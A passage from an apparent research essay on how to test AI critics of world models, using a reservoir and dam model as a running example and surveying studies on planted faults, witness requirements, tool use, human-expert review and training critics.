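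Other teams use wrong outputs in place of broken programs. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran mutated programs and collected 1,640 outputs that differed from the correct ones. A good specification should accept the correct outputs and reject these. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, but only 28% of its specifications passed, partly because the test also required proofs that were hard to produce. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use wrong outputs to train models to write specifications. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the model earns more reward if its specification rejects 100 as the answer for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

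*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single mutation score can mislead. For one small program with 33 mutants, an empty specification scored 0.09 because the verifier failed on some mutants for unrelated reasons. An exact specification scored only 0.94 because two mutants behaved like the original. The score also doesn't show which part of a specification needs correcting.

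A reservoir developer could apply the method by deliberately breaking the controller. If the verifier approves a controller that never opens the gate, the world model or the safety specification must be too loose. This check takes little effort and needs no critic, but it would not reveal that a model omits debris, because the verifier rejects that controller whether it uses the trusted model or one without debris.

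### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Results from planted faults are useful only if critics find real faults about as often as planted ones. They may not, since Mahmud's critics missed real hardware bugs about three times as often as bugs planted in the same designs.

Better operators can narrow the gap. Amaral and colleagues studied 1,475 likely bug fixes from 112 public projects and turned common corrections into ten new operators, such as swapping two neighbouring statements. Specifications caught the mutants from these operators significantly less often than mutants from older, general-purpose ones. Someone testing critics of world models could build operators in the same way from corrections engineers have made to earlier models of dams. Castro and colleagues went further and planted only errors that had occurred naturally while they were developing their guide.

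Omissions are harder to imitate, because testers can only plant omissions they have thought of. To delete debris from a model, for example, a tester has to know that debris jams gates, and a critic has probably learned this from similar sources. Planted omissions therefore tend to be well known, and a critic's recall is probably higher on them than on the omissions that worry developers most.

A tester can get some idea of the difference by choosing omissions that vary in how well known they are. She might ask divers, electricians and dam operators for causes of failure that textbooks rarely mention. If a critic found 80% of the common omissions and 20% of the obscure ones, she would be unwise to expect it to find more than 20% of the causes that no expert named. If recall were almost as high on the obscure omissions as on the common ones, she would have more reason for confidence, but she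 still would not have measured recall on the causes that no expert named.

### Past failures and withheld revisions

Some omissions from a model are discovered only after an accident. A tester could take the model as it stood before the accident, withhold later documents from the critic, and ask the critic to review it. The fault would be real, and the people who built the model would not have known about it.

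However, current AI models have been trained on accounts of famous accidents. A critic that warns about flooded backup generators at a coastal nuclear plant may be recalling the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Changing the names and setting helps a little, but a fair test needs accidents that happened after the critic's training data ends or that never became public. Past accidents also reveal only the faults that caused visible harm, and investigators may disagree about whether an error in the world model caused a given accident.

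Testing a critic against withheld expert revisions avoids some of these problems. Suppose engineers at a dam company add debris to their model after a near miss. A tester gives the critic the earlier version, withholds the revision, and uses it as ground truth. Company files are less likely to be in the critic's training data, and revisions are much more common than disasters. Paina and colleagues similarly scored AI agents against software bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months.

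Many revisions don't correct a fault, because engineers also rename variables, add detail and update the model after changing the dam. The tester can run the verifier on the versions before and after each revision and keep the revisions that change the safety verdict, as with mutants. She would also need to establish that the revised content was already true of the dam when the engineers wrote the old version.

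Like other human labels, the revisions can't show which of the critic's remaining objections are false. There seem to be no published results from either method for models of physical systems. A company with a long history of model revisions could start with its own archive and plant faults of the types that rarely appear there.

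## Which lessons carry over

Few developers have an archive of corrected world models to test a critic on, so most will have to start with methods that worked on code and mathematics and decide which to trust on a world model, such as a model of a river.

To judge whether a method carries over, we can ask whether it relies on something a world model lacks. For example, running a program can show whether a criticism of it is correct, but running the reservoir model only shows how the model behaves, not whether the river behaves the same way.

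| Lesson | Why it works | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Report misses and false alarms separately | The two mistakes have different costs | Fully |
| Demand a witness | A concrete case is easier to check than a general complaint | For internal faults only |
| Reason before giving a verdict | The reasoning can then influence the verdict | Fully |
| Combine different models | Different critics may miss different flaws | For internal faults only |
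| Give critics tools | A tool works out consequences exactly | For internal faults only |
| Pair critics with human experts | Experts can discard false alarms | For internal faults only |
| Train critics on planted faults | The right answer is known, so developers can reward it | Not on present evidence |

The methods marked "for internal faults only" may still help with representational faults, but only if someone finds the necessary facts outside the documents.

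### Counting misses and false alarms separately

Two critics with similar accuracy can make very different kinds of mistakes. In *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), AI models judged whether programs contained memory errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 4 errors and raised 354 false alarms, while GPT-5.4 missed 165 and raised 230. The totals are similar, at 358 and 395 mistakes, but Sonnet would be a much better choice for checking a model of a dam, where a missed error is worse than a false alarm. The difference between misses and false alarms matters in any subject, and a developer can measure the rates of both on models of invented dams.

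The best balance between the two rates does depend on the subject. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI gave up some recall in its code reviewer because engineers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want a comment to appear only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let p be the chance that the comment is right, S the saving if it is, V the cost of checking it and F the extra cost of a false alarm. The condition is

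pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0, or p > (V + F)/(S + F)

For an ordinary bug, S might be 3 hours of work and V and F half an hour each, so a comment needs at least a 29% chance of being right to be worth investigating. For a flaw that could make a dam overflow, S might be worth 10,000 hours, V 40 hours and F 10 hours. The threshold is then about 0.5%, so an engineer should investigate many objections that will turn out to be wrong.

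### Demanding a witness

The best recent evidence for witnesses comes from *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026). Its system, VeriSpec, searches for contradictions in OpenAI's Model Spec, a long document in ordinary language that describes how OpenAI's AI models should behave.

VeriSpec works in three steps:

1. It divides the document into 405 rules. Each has a condition and a required behaviour, along with any examples and exceptions that affect its meaning.
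2. It groups rules that concern similar topics and have the same level of authority. The 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs, but the 32 groups contain only 5 to 26 rules each.
3. Claude Opus 5 searches each group five times for conflicts.

To report a conflict, Claude has to describe a concrete situation where both rules apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict. If P₁ and P₂ are the conditions of two rules and Q₁ and Q₂ the behaviours they require, the rules conflict if

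∃s: P₁(s) and P₂(s) hold, and no response satisfies both Q₁(s) and Q₂(s)

A situation s in which two rules conflict serves as the witness. For example, a developer asks for only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" because another program will read the output. One rule requires the AI model to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

The team compared VeriSpec with simpler methods that also used Claude Opus 5 and five attempts. Two reviewers checked every reported conflict:

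| Method | Witness and arguments required | Conflicts reported | Conflicts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | No | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to an AI agent | No | 9 | 0 |
| Text of each section | Yes | 10 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by section | Yes | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic | No | 221 | 3 |
| VeriSpec (rules grouped by topic) | Yes | 13 | 5 |

The last two rows differ only in whether reports had to include the witness and the two arguments. Requiring them cut the number of reports from 221 to 13 and raised precision from 1.4% to 38.5%. Without this requirement, most of the invalid reports described conflicts that an exception or something else in the document resolved. Grouping by topic also mattered, because a search by section can't find conflicts between rules in different sections.

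The numbers are too small to show that a witness helps a critic find more real conflicts. Xie and colleagues also didn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains. Eight of VeriSpec's 13 reports failed the reviewers' check even though each came with a witness, so someone still has to check the critic's arguments. The team sent the five confirmed conflicts to the document's developers at OpenAI, who responded positively and began internal discussions.

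VeriSpec tests whether rules are consistent, not whether anything is true of the world. Its witnesses can be imaginary, because two rules conflict if they give incompatible instructions in any feasible situation. In the same way, a critic could show that two modules of the reservoir model contradict each other. But leaving out debris doesn't make the model inconsistent. To expose that omission, a witness has to be something the real river can do.

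A strict rule about witnesses could also suppress a correct objection that the critic can't demonstrate. A developer could keep such objections on a separate list and require the critic to give a source for each. In Specula, Cheng and colleagues similarly require AI agents to cite the code, comment or revision that supports each property they expect a system to have. This matters because agents often assume textbook properties that a real system may lack. The database MongoDB, for example, can be set to report data as committed before writing it to disk, which the textbook protocol forbids.

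### Reasoning first

AI models write their answers from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after a verdict can't change it. This is true for any subject, so a critic of world models should also reason before giving its verdict. Mahmud found that models that already reasoned at length gained little from this order, so the benefit for current models may be small.

A fixed checking procedure can also help. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), a structured procedure made a critic of mathematical solutions substantially better even without tools, and letting the critic run Python code improved it further. But reasoning about the reservoir's documents can't reveal how often severe storms cut the power if the documents don't contain that information.

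### Combining different critics

A model asked repeatedly mostly makes the same mistakes, so it makes more sense to add a critic that misses different flaws. If one critic finds 60% of the flaws in a world model, a second that also finds 60%, with misses unrelated to the first's, would raise the total to 84%. If the second found only a fifth of the flaws the first missed, the total would be 68%.

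Changing the material an AI model works from may help more than changing the model. Rashid and Malik (2026), in *LLM2Alloy*, asked a model to write tests for software from its documentation. The tests from three separate runs missed a bug that was exposed when the model first wrote a formal specification in the language Alloy and derived the tests from that. For another program, a specification based on the code included a concept that the one based on the documentation left out.

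The closest evidence on world models comes from factory simulations. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) reports that an AI agent built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts. The remaining attempts all failed silently, meaning that the model ran but gave wrong answers. Only comparison with correct reference models revealed all of these failures, and a developer modelling a new dam has no such reference.

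Rebuilding a model independently can still help. In the same study, an agent rebuilt a model of a robotic welding workshop from a published description, using two simulation programs. Comparing the agent's models with the human experts' published model exposed an error in the experts' model. After the researchers corrected the error, the agent's models agreed with the experts' model to within 1%.

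This is good evidence that AI systems can find errors in a published, expert-built model of a physical system. But all three models rest on the same study of the workshop, so comparing them can't reveal anything that study left out. The lesson about combining critics therefore carries over for internal faults, but to find representational faults, the critics also need different sources of information about the world.

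### Giving critics tools

Tools help AI models critique code. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole program and run code.

How much a tool helps depends on whether it provides the information the task requires. *Wake 5* (2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on a blockchain program, with and without tools that locate functions and show what calls them. The models found 38, 32 and 32 of 55 known bugs with the tools, compared with 39, 34 and 32 without. With the tools, they correctly dismissed slightly more of the 79 cases that weren't bugs, though chance could explain the difference. None of the tools could determine whether an attacker's input could reach a vulnerable part of the program, which a security review has to establish.

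In another experiment in *Wake 5*, an AI agent used a solver to calculate inputs that should trigger failures in a set of artificial programs, then ran the programs on those inputs to confirm the failures. In each of five runs, it triggered all 153 possible failures within 33 to 79 minutes. Three conventional tools that try random inputs triggered a median of 70 to 75 failures in eight hours. A critic could use a solver in the same way to find a combination of inflow and gate failure that makes the modelled reservoir overflow.

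Chess is close to an ideal case for tools, because a program can check many claims about a position exactly. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) tested an AI judge on 29 statements from chess commentary that human annotators had confidently marked as wrong. The judge missed 21% of them with chess tools and 48% without. No existing program contains the rules governing a river as completely as a chess program contains the rules of chess.

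#### How tools can mislead a critic

A critic often has to translate a text before a tool can check it, and the translation can remove the error. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that the system had failed to preserve the meaning of 22 of 117 incorrect steps, but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, the system had automatically corrected a small mistake that stopped the translation from compiling. A critic that converts a reservoir module for a simulator could similarly repair a mismatch between hourly and daily flows and then report that the module works.

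AI-written checks can also enforce requirements that nobody stated. *VerifierBench* (2026) identifies 16 AI-written checking programs that rejected valid solutions for this reason. One rejected all nine valid solutions to a banking task because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless lookup.

A model can also pass a model checker and still be wrong. *Event-B Agent* (2026) describes an AI-written model of an algorithm that searches for the smallest value of a function. The model checker found no error, but the model was correct only when the smallest value was 3.

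A test copied from the model will also share its errors. In an example from *Wake 5*, a program credits customers with twice what they deposit. If an AI agent copies that rule into its test, the test passes. An independent rule, that credited balances must never exceed the money held, exposes the mistake. Similarly, in a reservoir model, the change in stored water must equal the inflow minus everything that leaves. This rule would expose a release that the model failed to subtract from storage. It wouldn't expose the model's omission of debris, because water is conserved whether or not the gate jams.

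### Working with human experts

In OpenAI's 2024 study, people working with a critic helped mainly by discarding its false alarms. An engineer should also be able to do this for internal faults reported in a world model, because she can check them against the documents. Developers of world models would want more from her, such as knowledge of the river that the critic lacks, but studies of code don't test whether experts supply it.

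No published study seems to have tested whether experts find more faults in formal models when AI helps them review. Such help could be useful, since *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in one mathematical collection and 38.5% in another.

The closest experiments tested AI help with writing formal proofs and specifications, and their results are mixed. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked seven people to translate mathematical proofs into Lean. Access to AI tools raised the probability of a correct translation by 30 percentage points (95% interval: 10 to 50). In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), students using ChatGPT did no better overall, although it helped somewhat in working out what to specify. Both studies used tools that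 are now out of date.

*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 papers and finds that language models handle the syntax of formal models well but struggle with their meaning. The researchers behind one experiment it describes recommend that a developer first list the properties a system should have, then ask an AI model for any she missed. An engineer could likewise list causes of gate failure before seeing the critic's list, so that she isn't limited to its ideas.

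Experts can also rely too much on an AI critic. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee of safety. That would be especially harmful for a world model whose status depends on a human audit, because the audit might then add very little to the AI review.

### Training critics on planted faults

A developer can plant faults in models of invented dams and reward a critic for finding them. The harder question is whether the critic would then find other kinds of fault, or faults in models of other systems. Several recent studies train a critic in one field and test it in another:

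- In *SIFT* (2026), a checker of AI models' written reasoning scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the kind of task it was trained on and about 0.63 on others. The score is the chance that the checker ranks a good example above a bad one, so guessing gives 0.5.
- In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on planted errors in symbolic puzzles raised a checker's F1 score on mathematics from 4.1 to 19.2 out of 100, which is still very low.
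- In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic trained on mathematics raised another model's accuracy on a test that includes physics and finance from 21.6% to 30.4%. But the critic's own accuracy in judging answers was 51% on that test, compared with 93% on mathematics.

So some skill transfers, but much is lost. *CritICL* (2026) gave AI models written critiques of earlier mistakes and found that critiques from another field helped less than those from the same field. This may be because some mistakes, such as missing constraints and wrong assumptions, occur in many fields, while others, such as confusing two scientific concepts, are specific to one. A critic trained on code may therefore learn to check for missing constraints without learning the facts it needs to spot a particular one, such as that debris can jam gates.

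The training method also seems to matter. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on planted errors did not teach models to correct themselves, even though the planted errors closely resembled the models' own. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), reinforcement learning with planted errors helped models recover from mistakes, and the improvement extended to subjects such as law and engineering. Both studies concern models that solve problems, so they are only indirect evidence about critics.

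A developer could also reward a critic for results instead of for finding planted faults. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) rewarded a critic when the agent it advised completed its task, and the critic also helped other agents and worked on new tasks. However, the result that matters for a reservoir is whether it overflows, and overflows are too rare to train a critic.

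The best design for a critic may differ between fields. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the ranking of four designs on mathematics did not hold across a wider range of subjects. None of these studies tested a critic on models of physical systems, so a developer who trains a critic on planted faults should not assume anything about its recall on other faults before measuring it.

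### From a vague remark to a checkable claim

Suppose a critic reviews the reservoir model and reports: "The list of gate failures may be incomplete." This is true, but it's true of almost any model, and an engineer can't do anything with it. The developer could send it back and require the critic to improve it step by step:

1. **Name the missing item.** The critic replies that debris could jam the gate and that the model has no such event. An engineer can confirm the second part by searching the model.
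2. **Give a witness.** The critic finds an entry in the operator's log from an ordinary storm. The gate had power and received the command to open, but released no water for four hours, until a crew removed a tree trunk. In the model, a gate with power always opens, so no run of the model matches the entry.
3. **Check the context.** The critic searches the maintenance records for anything that would make the entry irrelevant, such as a steel screen installed since then, and finds nothing.
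4. **Show that it matters.** The critic adds debris to the model, with jams in 1% of severe storms, and reruns the verifier. The yearly risk of overflow rises from 0.00001 to 0.00011, just above the limit of 0.0001.
5. **Say what evidence would settle it.** The proof fails if debris jams the gate in more than 0.9% of severe storms. The critic proposes counting jams during storms at similar dams. If 100 storms produced four or more, that would be strong evidence against the proof, because it would happen only about 1% of the time if the true rate were 0.9%.

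The log contradicts the model, which establishes the complaint's first claim, that the model leaves out a real event. The second claim, that the reservoir is unsafe, still depends on how often jams happen in severe storms. The developer can correct the model at once, and either collect the records or install a screen.

The critic had a witness only because someone had recorded the jam. Without that record, the critic could still have named debris, calculated the 0.9% and proposed the same count, but the engineer would have had to decide whether the objection was worth investigating.
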